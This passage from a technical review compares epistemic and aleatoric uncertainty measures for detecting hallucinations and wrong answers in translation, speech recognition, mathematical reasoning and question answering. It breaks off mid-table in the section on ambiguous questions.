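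A copied sentence can have lower total uncertainty than an ordinary one but higher epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an English sentence with several good translations has a total uncertainty of 1.20 nats per token, of which 0.05 are epistemic. A copied French sentence might have a total of 0.40, of which 0.10 are epistemic. The French sentence would then look less suspicious than the English one by total uncertainty, but more suspicious by epistemic uncertainty.

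Disagreement between ensemble members can also fail as a signal if all members confidently copy the input. When the English–French ensemble received German text, mutual information had an AUROC of only 0.39. Reverse mutual information reached 0.68, much lower than its 0.95 when the same ensemble received French.

Malinin and Gales also found that including lower-ranked beam candidates generally helped to recognise unfamiliar inputs, but had little effect on detecting poor outputs or made detection worse. These candidates show how the ensemble responds to the input, but they dilute the evidence about the output that the system returned.

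### What the two tasks say about hallucination

On familiar inputs, ensemble members may agree and still be wrong, so the uncertainty in each member's own predictions, which total uncertainty includes, can be a better sign of a mistake than disagreement between members. Disagreement is more useful for detecting inputs unlike the training data, because uncertainty about which of several good translations to choose is irrelevant to that task.

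Neither task measures hallucination directly, because poor outputs include omissions and misspelled names as well as invented content. If an English–German system leaves a French sentence untranslated, the output is useless to the user but contains nothing invented. An uncertainty score can therefore work very well for identifying French input without detecting any hallucinations.

Some systems hallucinate on most unfamiliar inputs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) gave recordings without speech to Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The large-v3 version hallucinated text for 87% of them, and the small version for 73%. Using a score to filter out such recordings would prevent many hallucinations, even if the score contained no information about the words in the transcript.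 The same score would be much less useful for hallucinations on ordinary inputs, which the most detailed study in translation examines.

### Hallucinated translations

In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) collected hallucinations that a German–English Transformer produced on ordinary, clean text. They define a hallucination as a translation detached from its source. It may repeat words and phrases endlessly, or be fluent but have little or nothing to do with the source. For example, the system translated a German sentence about moving into the rooms, opening the windows and taking a deep breath as "The staff were very friendly and helpful". A mistranslated name doesn't count, because it is still an attempt to translate the source.

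Professional translators labelled 3,415 translations that looked suspicious to at least one detector. They found 294 hallucinations, 1,073 other errors and 2,048 correct translations. The comparison includes two uncertainty scores:

- *Sequence log-probability* is the average log probability of the translation's tokens under one model. Apart from its sign, it is the single-model version of the joint-sequence score that did best in Malinin and Gales.
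- *Dropout dissimilarity* compares the translation with ten others that the model writes while random parts of the network are switched off. The less the texts overlap, the higher the score.

Each detector flagged the worst 0.4% of about 1.3 million translations. Sequence log-probability found more hallucinations than any other detector that works without a reference translation, and about as many as COMET, a quality measure that needs one. Dropout dissimilarity did fairly well, but most of the hallucinations it found were ones that log-probability also flagged.

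This is evidence only against the need for a crude measure of disagreement, because dropout dissimilarity compares finished texts and ignores their probabilities. In Malinin and Gales, comparing the texts written by different ensemble members gave an AUROC of 0.81 for scrambled English and 0.47 for French, well below reverse mutual information. Guerreiro and colleagues did not test a deep ensemble or the two entropy components. Their dataset also leaves out any hallucination that every detector missed, so it can't show how often confident hallucinations escape detection.

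Dropout was more useful for repairing translations. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations flagged using log-probability, generated ten alternatives for each with dropout, and kept the one that an automatic quality estimator rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to a third. A small random change to the network was therefore often enough to produce a good translation, so many hallucinations do come with disagreement between nearby versions of a model. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair. They often contained long passages common in the training data, which separately trained models could plausibly all learn.

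Other detectors use the relation between translation and source. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much each token contributed to the output. On human-labelled English–Chinese and German–English translations, their detector outperformed classifiers built on quality estimation or large pretrained models.

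### Newer tests in translation

The newest comparison of dropout with plain probability covers translation errors in general. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which words human editors would change or mark as errors. Their epistemic score is the variance of a word's negative log probability over ten runs with dropout. The table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds.

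| Score | mBART-50, encyclopedia text | NLLB, social media and biomedical text |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Negative log probability | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Dropout variance | 0.47 | 0.26 |

Dropout variance narrowly leads on both datasets. It depends on a word's probability as well as on disagreement, because the logarithm magnifies changes in small probabilities. If dropout lowers a word's probability from 0.9 to 0.8, the negative log probability rises by 0.12, compared with 0.69 for a drop from 0.2 to 0.1. Improbable words can therefore have a high variance even when their probabilities vary no more than those of likely words.

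Sarti and colleagues also had six editors revise the same NLLB translations. The more editors they counted, the more strongly dropout variance correlated with the number who had changed a word. Editors can disagree about a word because several wordings are acceptable, so part of what this "epistemic" score predicts may be aleatoric. Sarti and colleagues did not test dropout on Aya, the only large language model in the study. On Aya's translations, entropy had an average precision of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for negative log probability and 0.05 for guessing.

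Confident hallucinations are still hard to detect with probability scores. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) trained a detector on 45,000 synthetic examples of Sinhala–English translation and applied it to eight translation systems. The detector flagged fluent, confident translations that log probability had not flagged. But people have not yet labelled the systems' translations, so the detector's precision on them is unknown.

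Some work on reducing hallucinations doesn't use uncertainty scores. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) finds training examples with a model that estimates how close a translation is in meaning to its source. Like the entailment check for summaries, this comparison could catch shared errors.

### Newer tests in speech recognition

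Speech recognisers can hallucinate the same phrases repeatedly. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) found a set of phrases that Whisper often produces when there is no speech, and removing them from transcripts reduced the word error rate. The models in an ensemble could all make this kind of error.

Whisper's built-in confidence values are poor at finding hallucinations in real speech. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) used 3,611 human-labelled transcripts from Whisper large-v3, of which 24% contained fluent text with no basis in the audio. They trained a classifier on each transcript's average log probability, its repetitiveness and Whisper's estimated probability that nobody was speaking. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 24%, whereas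 flagging every transcript would score 38% at the dataset's overall hallucination rate. F1 depends on the chosen threshold, so these values may still rank transcripts better than the score suggests, but they are a poor basis for a simple alarm. A classifier using Whisper's internal states reached an F1 of 62% without needing a reference transcript.

Plain uncertainty measures did better with two newer models that process both speech and text. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (Waldendorf, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Tsymbalov, 2026) compared average entropy and perplexity, a transformation of average log probability, with classifiers trained on the models' attention patterns. On VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech dataset, entropy had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.49 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.44 for Voxtral-3B. The best attention classifiers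 reached 0.58 for Qwen-2-Audio and 0.67 for Voxtral-3B. On noisy telephone conversations, perplexity reached 0.69 for Qwen-2-Audio and beat the attention classifiers, which had been trained on VoxPopuli.

Waldendorf and colleagues conclude that uncertainty detects hallucinations better in noisy speech, but relative to guessing, it did better on VoxPopuli. About 3% of the VoxPopuli transcripts were hallucinated, compared with 21% of Qwen-2-Audio's telephone transcripts, so guessing would score 0.03 on the first and 0.21 on the second. The labels are also incomplete, because they come from an automatic rule that identified only 44% of the hallucinations in a human-labelled sample, although 98% of those it flagged were genuine.

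For models that answer questions about recordings, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) finds that comparing the meanings of several answers, or having the model check its own answer, works better than token-level uncertainty on general audio reasoning. Each score again comes from a single model rather than from disagreement within an ensemble.

*Pisets* (Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues, 2026) tested disagreement between transcripts as a sign of errors in speech recognition. It compared Whisper's transcript with one from a different recogniser, Wav2Vec2, and with Whisper's own transcript of a slowed-down recording. On seven Russian lecture recordings, neither kind of disagreement reliably beat Whisper's token probabilities at finding wrong words. Marking about 5% of words as uncertain captured 35% of the errors, excluding words missing from the transcript. Both disagreement measures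 used only whether the transcripts differed, so they discarded the probabilities that an entropy decomposition would use. Seven recordings are also too few to settle which signal is better.

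## Mathematical reasoning and fine-tuned language models

For captioning, translation and speech recognition, researchers built ensembles by training several networks separately. This is rarely practical with large language models, so some researchers make all the ensemble members from one pretrained model. The most detailed comparison of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on such an ensemble uses mathematical problems. Epistemic uncertainty detected wrong answers much better than chance, but usually slightly less well than aleatoric uncertainty. Both worked in large part because wrong answers tend to be longer.

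### Making an ensemble from one model

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, point out that one large model can already strain a computer's memory and that five often won't fit at all. They keep a single copy of the model and give each ensemble member its own small set of extra weights. These weights come from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of *fine-tuning*, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset. LoRA leaves each pretrained weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

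W = W₀ + BA

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W₀ holds 16.8 million numbers. At *rank* 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they hold only 65,536. Such a pair is called an *adapter*, and training several adapters from different random starting values gives a LoRA ensemble.

A *Bayesian adapter* replaces fixed adapter weights with probability distributions. *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods, BLoB and TFB, which treat each number in A as a Gaussian random variable and keep B fixed. BLoB learns the averages and spreads of these variables during training, while TFB searches for a suitable spread without further training. Each random draw of A gives one ensemble member. The paper's own method, also called TokUR, has no adapters and adds random noise directly to the model's weights.

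| Method | What differs between members | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | All weights | Training data and network design |
| LoRA ensemble | Separately trained adapters | Pretrained weights and fine-tuning data |
| Bayesian adapter | Random draws around one trained adapter | Pretrained weights and the centre of the adapter's distribution |
| TokUR | Random noise | All trained weights |

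Ensemble members that share pretrained weights tend to share the pretrained model's mistakes. If the model has learned the wrong birthday for someone, five adapters trained on arithmetic will probably all repeat it. Disagreement between adapters mainly reflects what the fine-tuning data leave undecided, which may be very different from what the pretraining data left out. *ST-LoRA* (2026), which applies adapters to image segmentation, says that a LoRA ensemble explores only functions near the pretrained model, and that the adapters' rank affects how well the ensemble represents epistemic uncertainty.

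The entropy formula works on any of these ensembles. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026), for example, applies it at each token to several adapters on one frozen model and attributes the remaining disagreement to the spread of the posterior over weights. But how accurately the adapters reflect that spread depends on the method that produced them.

Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have tested Bayesian adapters mainly on simple multiple-choice questions, by comparing the model's confidence with its accuracy. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes a test of this kind on less familiar questions. A model fine-tuned with C-LoRA, one of the methods compared, answered 87% of questions correctly on the dataset used for fine-tuning, but only 46% in chemistry and 40% in physics. Its calibration error, the average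 gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 6.5 percentage points to 26 in chemistry and 30 in physics. These scores describe the averaged predictions, so they can't show whether epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty detects errors better.

### Tests of LoRA ensembles

In an early study, *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) computed both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They trained five adapters for Mistral-7b on multiple-choice questions. Each adapter had 3.4 million weights, about 0.05% of the model's total. Because every answer was a single letter, they didn't have to combine uncertainties over a long text.

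On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the ensemble members began to overfit after a couple of passes through the training data. Their loss on new questions rose, although their accuracy hardly fell. Averaging their predictions made this rise much smaller, because the members had become confident in different answers.

Balabanov and Linander then gave this ensemble exam questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. After three passes, when the ensemble had its lowest loss on new CommonsenseQA questions, many of its wrong exam answers had high total uncertainty but low epistemic uncertainty. After six passes, epistemic uncertainty had risen more for wrong answers than for right ones. This fits the prediction that overconfidence moves the signal from the aleatoric component to the epistemic one if the members' guesses differ. The evidence is only suggestive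 because Balabanov and Linander plotted the distributions of both scores but did not calculate how well either detects errors.

They did calculate AUROCs for telling datasets apart. Surprisingly, an ensemble trained on the science and mathematics questions had higher total and epistemic uncertainty on new questions from those subjects than on social science or CommonsenseQA questions. They attribute this to the scientific questions being harder. A high epistemic score is therefore not a reliable sign that a question comes from outside the fine-tuning data.

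Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested how well disagreement between adapters predicts errors. They trained five adapters each for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 27B and took one answer from each adapter. They measured disagreement as *semantic entropy*, the entropy over groups of answers that mean the same thing. For comparison, they also computed it for five randomly sampled answers from one model and for one model's answers to five paraphrases of the question. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

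| Questions | Model | Five adapters | Five random answers | Five paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Llama 3 8B | 0.499 | 0.731 | 0.705 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.498 | 0.636 | 0.761 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 3 8B | 0.598 | 0.533 | 0.518 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Gemma 3 27B | 0.500 | 0.383 | 0.334 |

On general knowledge, disagreement between adapters did no better than guessing. The adapters may have been too alike, since they all started from the same pretrained model and trained for only one pass. If all five always gave the same answer, every score would be zero and the AUROC would be 0.5. Variation among answers sampled from one model, which the standard formula would count as aleatoric, was much more informative.

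The adapter score compares finished answers and doesn't subtract the uncertainty within each ensemble member, so it is not the epistemic component. The mathematics results are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives two definitions of a correct answer. In the main text, an answer is correct if it overlaps enough with the reference. In the appendix, the answer and the reference must imply each other. A worked solution with one wrong number could easily pass the overlap test.

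### How TokUR works

TokUR makes its ensemble members by adding noise in a few selected directions. It first factorises a weight matrix by singular value decomposition:

W₀ = U diag(d) Vᵀ

The columns of U are directions in the matrix's output, and the numbers in d measure how strongly the matrix acts along each one. TokUR keeps the eight strongest directions, U′, and adds random noise along them:

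W = W₀ + U′εᵀ

Every number in ε comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the *perturbation strength*. Zhang and colleagues set σ to 0.1 and add the noise to the query and key matrices in every attention layer. These matrices control how much each earlier token influences the next prediction.

The original model, without noise, writes the answer. Noisy copies then compute next-token probabilities at each position in that answer, and the entropy formula gives total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for the position. Zhang and colleagues treat the noise as a fresh draw at every position. They add up the values to score the whole response:

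U(response) = Σₜ U(token t)

This is the chain-rule estimator that Malinin and Gales used for translation, but without dividing by length.

Each estimate uses only two noisy copies, so the epistemic component can't exceed 0.69 nats per token and tends to be too low. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates have high variance. More copies might improve the epistemic component's results.

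### Which component found more wrong answers

Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models on 1,300 school problems from GSM8K, 500 competition problems from MATH500 and 5,000 harder problems from DeepScaleR. They counted a response as wrong if its final answer was not numerically or symbolically equal to the correct one. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Problems | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
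|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | MATH500 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.797 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GSM8K | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | DeepScaleR | 0.836 | 0.835 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.783 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepScaleR | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.849 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | MATH500 | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.790 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | GSM8K | 0.777 | 0.788 | 0.708 |
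| Qwen 2.5 3B | DeepScaleR | 0.763 | 0.775 | 0.733 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH500 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.819 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.802 | 0.807 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepScaleR | 0.761 | 0.764 | 0.736 |

The aleatoric component scores higher than the epistemic component in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Its lead averages 0.029 overall, with averages of 0.012 for the Llama models and 0.046 for the Qwen models. The epistemic component scores higher only with Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, by 0.004, which is about the standard deviation of each score across three random seeds.

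Zhang and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty effectively identifies incorrect reasoning and outperforms the alternatives on all three sets of problems. The first claim is true, but the second is too strong, because DeepConf beat the epistemic component on GSM8K with all four models. DeepConf is a score based on the log probabilities of the most likely tokens from one model. With Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.750 for the epistemic component.

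For the Llama models, total and aleatoric uncertainty have almost identical AUROCs, which suggests the epistemic component is a very small part of the total. For the Qwen models, total uncertainty does slightly worse than aleatoric uncertainty on every dataset, so adding the epistemic component makes detection worse.

A mathematical problem usually has one right answer, and these ensemble members share all their trained weights. Both conditions should favour the aleatoric component. But many words in a solution could be changed without making it wrong, which should favour the epistemic component. These effects are hard to separate because the test gives each response one overall score.

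In tests of Qwen 2.5 3B outside mathematics, the two components were about equally good at detecting errors in logic puzzles and computer programs. The largest difference was on a puzzle about rotating coloured cubes, where the epistemic component had an AUROC of 0.60 and the aleatoric one had 0.57. The scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between random seeds, so this difference doesn't clearly favour the epistemic component either.

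### The effect of response length

The scores are sums, so they tend to grow with the length of a response. A 150-token solution with an average uncertainty of 0.10 nats per token scores 15, while a 300-token solution with an average of 0.08 scores 24. Harder problems often need longer solutions, so a summed score can detect errors even if it contains little information about individual tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by using the number of tokens alone as a score, and by averaging their scores over tokens instead of adding them. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.2 1B.

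| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.763 | 0.657 | 0.787 |
| Epistemic, summed | 0.797 | 0.718 | 0.829 |
| Aleatoric, summed | 0.806 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| Negative log probability, summed | 0.794 | 0.737 | 0.826 |
| Epistemic, averaged | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.621 |
| Aleatoric, averaged | 0.570 | 0.709 | 0.560 |
| Negative log probability, averaged | 0.554 | 0.690 | 0.538 |

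On MATH500 and DeepScaleR, length alone comes within 0.05 of both summed components. Averaging the scores instead of adding them makes both components much worse on these datasets and puts the epistemic component ahead by 0.047 on MATH500 and 0.061 on DeepScaleR. On GSM8K, the aleatoric component stays ahead. Aleatoric uncertainty's advantage in detecting wrong answers therefore depends partly on adding the scores.

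Averaging corrects imperfectly for length. A long solution may contain many routine words that dilute a few very uncertain steps, so the averaged scores could understate how useful token uncertainty is. Comparing right and wrong solutions of similar length would be a fairer test.

The same ablation weakens the case for adding noise at all. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison is between the summed TokUR scores and averaged negative log probability, which has an AUROC of only 0.554 on MATH500. Summing the negative log probabilities instead, which still needs only the original model, raises the AUROC to 0.794, almost the same as the epistemic component's 0.797.

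Problem difficulty can also inflate the scores, since hard problems produce both more uncertainty and more errors. Zhang and colleagues sorted 5,500 other problems into 11 levels by how often Qwen 2.5 3B failed them. At every level, wrong answers from Llama 3.2 1B had higher uncertainty than right ones on all three scores. The scores therefore reflect more than difficulty, although they generally became less reliable as difficulty rose.

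Comparing several answers to the same question also controls for the question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues sampled 512 answers per question, drew random subsets, kept the 10% of each subset with the lowest averaged uncertainty and took a majority vote. On MATH500, with subsets of 64 answers, selecting by epistemic uncertainty gave 35.4% accuracy with Llama 3.2 1B, compared with 33.6% for aleatoric uncertainty. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.9% and 59.4%. On GSM8K, the differences were at most 0.3 percentage points, and each measure did better with one of the two models. Epistemic uncertainty may therefore be slightly better for choosing between solutions to hard problems, even though it is usually worse at detecting wrong answers when summed.

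### Choosing the amount of noise

The experimenter also controls how much TokUR's ensemble members disagree. If the noise is small, it changes each log probability roughly in proportion to σ, and the epistemic component is approximately

½ Σᵥ p̄(v) Var[log pₘ(v)]

where the variance is taken over the noisy copies. The component therefore grows with σ². Suppose two copies give two tokens probabilities of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51). The epistemic component is 0.0002 nats. If doubling the noise moves them to (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), it rises to 0.0008 nats, while the aleatoric component hardly changes.

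When the noise is small, doubling σ roughly quadruples every epistemic score and leaves their order unchanged. It also increases the epistemic share of total uncertainty, so that share is meaningful only for a given σ. Larger noise can change the order of the scores.

In Zhang and colleagues' ablation with Llama 3.2 1B, all three scores rose steadily with the noise level σ, then sharply above about 0.2. With very small noise, the epistemic component did not meaningfully improve on log probability. Very large noise made all three scores worse at detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues chose a σ of 0.1 based on these results, so the setting depends partly on how well the scores detected known errors.

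LoRA ensembles have a similar setting, the strength of the penalty that Balabanov and Linander place on adapters for moving away from the pretrained weights. A stronger penalty should make the adapters disagree less. They chose the strength by how well the ensemble predicted answers to validation questions. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior, and the fine-tuning data then determine where the adapters can still differ. TokUR applies noise with the same σ to every matrix, without using the training data. Its epistemic component therefore measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the weights. That sensitivity may be higher where the model learned little, but the noise doesn't guarantee this.

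When Zhang and colleagues raised the decoding temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, aleatoric uncertainty rose markedly but epistemic uncertainty stayed nearly constant.

### Finding the first mistake

Changing a model's input slightly can also reveal unstable predictions. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) add noise to *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, to find the step where a solution first goes wrong.

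In one example, Llama tracks football players as they swap positions and wrongly puts Claire at left midfielder instead of right midfielder. The original model gives "left" a probability of 0.773 and "right" 0.222. After a small perturbation, these become 0.696 and 0.295. Later, the model begins a sentence with "At", which has a probability of only 0.252 because "After" and "Now" would do just as well. The perturbation barely changes those probabilities.

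Disagreement between the original and perturbed versions can help here. If they are treated as a two-member ensemble and all unlisted tokens are counted as one, the epistemic component is higher at the mistaken "left" (about 0.004 nats) than at the harmless "At" (less than 0.0001 nats). The aleatoric component is lower at "left" (0.61 nats) than at "At" (1.35 nats), which would make the harmless token look more suspicious.

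Wen and colleagues use two related scores instead of the entropy formula. For the random score, they add noise 20 times and measure the variance of the chosen token's log probability. For the adversarial score, they move all the embeddings slightly in a direction that makes the response less likely and measure how far each token's log probability falls.

The test used 300 faulty solutions per model for mathematics and 300 for logic. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong step in each solution, and human checkers agreed with it in 93.9% of a sample of 180. The table shows how often that step was among the 10% of steps with the highest uncertainty scores. Each step's score is that of its most uncertain token.

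| Score | Maths: Llama | Maths: Qwen | Maths: Mistral | Logic: Llama | Logic: Qwen | Logic: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 20% | 23% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 13% |
| TokUR | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Random embedding noise | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Adversarial embedding change | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

All the perturbation methods find the first mistake more often than entropy does. The steps being compared come from the same solution, so its total length and difficulty can't explain the difference. This is some of the better evidence that instability provides information about reasoning errors that entropy doesn't. But it is only indirect evidence for the epistemic component, because Wen and colleagues report a single TokUR score and their own scores measure sensitivity to the input rather than to the weights.

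The adversarial method's advantage over entropy was smaller when newer models answered GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The method found 32% of first mistakes with gpt-oss-20b and 36% with Qwen3.5-27B, while entropy found 18% and 28%. With only 100 solutions per model, the Qwen3.5 difference could be due to chance. Random noise found 29% with Qwen3.5, about the same as entropy.

### Reasoning errors and invented facts

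Methods that detect wrong steps in a calculation may miss invented facts, and vice versa. Zhang et al. and Wen et al. also used FactScore, a test that breaks generated biographies into individual claims and checks whether each is true.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, about 52% of the claims were correct overall. Keeping only the half of the responses with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised this to 62%, while keeping the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45%. Response length may also have affected this result, which comes from one small model, Qwen 2.5 3B.

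Wen and colleagues found that embedding perturbation was also much weaker at detecting false claims in biographies. The best method compared several separately sampled responses and achieved AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.89. The researchers suggest that invented facts often depend only weakly on the preceding text, so perturbing that text does little to expose them.

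## Question answering and ambiguous questions

Vashurin and colleagues compared epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on question answering, using ensembles of recent language models. Aleatoric uncertainty detected wrong answers better in all six text tests and in three of four image tests. But they limited the text tests to questions with enough information to have one right answer. When a question has several correct answers, a model that has learned them all may still spread its probability widely, and researchers disagree about how to distinguish this from spread caused by a lack of knowledge.

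### From sampled answers to the two components

Vashurin and colleagues built two *checkpoint* ensembles by fine-tuning five copies each of Gemma-4-E2B and the larger Gemma-4-E4B on 17,261 factual questions. The copies in each ensemble started from the same pretrained weights but saw the questions in different orders. A third, *mixed* ensemble combined four different models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Gemma-4-E4B, Phi-4-multimodal and MiniCPM-o-4.5.

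The training questions came from AmbigQA, which collects questions that people really asked. According to *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026), AmbigQA supplies several rewritten versions of each ambiguous question, one per interpretation, each with its own answer. For example, a question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust has two answers, granite for the continents and mafic rock for the crust under the oceans. The models had to answer AmbigQA questions from memory, whereas the other dataset, CoQAR-U, supplies a passage with each question.

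Since an answer can be worded in many ways, Vashurin and colleagues computed semantic entropy. Each ensemble member sampled answers, and every member then calculated the probability of every answer in the combined pool. Otherwise, an answer missing from one member's small sample would get zero probability for that member, which would exaggerate disagreement. Another model grouped answers that implied each other. The researchers added up each member's probabilities within a group to get its probability for that meaning, then applied the usual formula to meanings instead of tokens.

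This procedure makes the epistemic component relatively noisy, because it averages log probabilities over the sampled answers instead of over all possible meanings. Suppose two members give two meanings probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each samples ten answers. The true epistemic component is 0.10 nats and the true aleatoric component is 0.51 nats, but their estimates have similar standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.10. Sampling noise therefore hides much more of the variation in the epistemic component, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests of error detection.

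### Which component found wrong answers

The text tests used 830 AmbigQA questions with a single interpretation and 1,000 CoQAR-U questions with complete passages. GPT-5.6 Luna judged the answers, accepting paraphrases and harmless extra detail. The table gives the AUROC for using the standard decomposition to detect wrong answers.

| Questions | Ensemble | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
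| AmbigQA | Gemma E2B | 0.844 | 0.844 | 0.633 |
| AmbigQA | Gemma E4B | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.697 |
| AmbigQA | Mixed | 0.769 | 0.751 | 0.578 |
| CoQAR-U | Gemma E2B | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.663 |
| CoQAR-U | Gemma E4B | 0.781 | 0.780 | 0.533 |
| CoQAR-U | Mixed | 0.752 | 0.744 | 0.721 |

The aleatoric component has the higher AUROC in all six tests, by at least 0.10 in five of them. In the sixth, the mixed ensemble on CoQAR-U, the difference is 0.022. That ensemble got only about 80 of the 1,000 questions wrong, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 and the difference could be due to chance.

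In the checkpoint ensembles, the epistemic component adds almost nothing to the aleatoric one. If conflicting guesses and uniform ignorance were separate groups of errors, as in the simple mixture described earlier, the component AUROCs for Gemma E2B on AmbigQA would imply an AUROC of about 0.98 for total uncertainty. The actual value is 0.844. The two components probably flag many of the same errors, and the larger aleatoric component dominates their sum.

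The mixed ensemble has the best epistemic score on CoQAR-U but the worst on AmbigQA, even though its members differ in much more than the order of their training examples, which should make their disagreement more informative. One possible reason is that a correct answer can cause disagreement if only one member knows it. Suppose one of four members is certain of the right answer and the others spread their probability evenly over 100 answers. The ensemble picks the right answer, with an epistemic component of 0.53 nats. If all four spread their probability evenly, the ensemble is almost certainly wrong, but the epistemic component is zero. The aleatoric component ranks the two cases correctly, at 3.45 nats for the first and 4.61 for the second. This could happen often on AmbigQA, where the mixed ensemble answered only 36% of the clear questions correctly, compared with 92% on CoQAR-U.

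For images, Vashurin and colleagues used only the mixed ensemble. They asked questions about 500 photographs from VQS, a set of questions about images, and asked what was shown in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They used grey masks to hide 10% or 30% of each VQS photograph, and the same share of the area around the object in each ImageNet photograph.

| Photographs | Share hidden | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
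|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQS | 10% | 0.831 | 0.819 | 0.797 |
| VQS | 30% | 0.802 | 0.809 | 0.744 |
| ImageNet | 10% | 0.726 | 0.715 | 0.719 |
| ImageNet | 30% | 0.774 | 0.765 | 0.726 |

The epistemic component leads only on ImageNet with 10% hidden, by 0.004, which is far too little to matter with about 500 photographs. The gaps on images are much smaller overall than those on text. Total uncertainty beats the aleatoric component by 0.008 to 0.018 in five of the mixed ensemble's six tests on text and images. Disagreement between these models therefore seems to add a little information.

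### Uncertainty that a clearer question would remove

For questions such as "Who won the race?", Vashurin and colleagues divide aleatoric uncertainty into *specification uncertainty*, which would disappear if the user's intention were known, and *residual aleatoric uncertainty*, which would remain.

To estimate them, they generate K clarified versions of the input and give every version to all M ensemble members. If pₘ,z is member m's prediction for clarification z, pₘ is that member's average over the clarifications and p̄ is the average over everything, then

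H(p̄) = (1/MK) Σₘ Σ_z H(pₘ,z) + (1/MK) Σₘ Σ_z KL(pₘ,z‖pₘ) + (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

The three terms are the residual aleatoric, specification and epistemic components. The specification component is the disagreement between one model's answers to different clarifications. The epistemic component is the disagreement between models after each has averaged over the clarifications.

Suppose there was a race in 2023 and another in 2024, and two models assign probabilities to Anna and Ben as possible winners. Each of the following cases has a total uncertainty of 0.69 nats.

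| Predictions | Residual | Specification | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are certain of Anna for 2023 and Ben for 2024 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Both models give Anna and Ben even odds for each year | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| One model is certain of Anna for both years, the other of Ben | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

The standard formula would count the uncertainty in the top and middle rows as aleatoric. In the top row, the system should ask which race the user means, but asking would not help in the middle row.

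Vashurin and colleagues tested whether specification uncertainty identifies inputs that lack information. The incomplete inputs were the 1,141 AmbigQA questions with several interpretations and the CoQAR-U passages from which the researchers had deleted the sentences containing the answer. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote five clarifications for each input. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing incomplete inputs from complete ones.

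| Inputs | Ensemble | Specification | Standard aleatoric | Standard epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQAR-U | Gemma E2B | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.600 |
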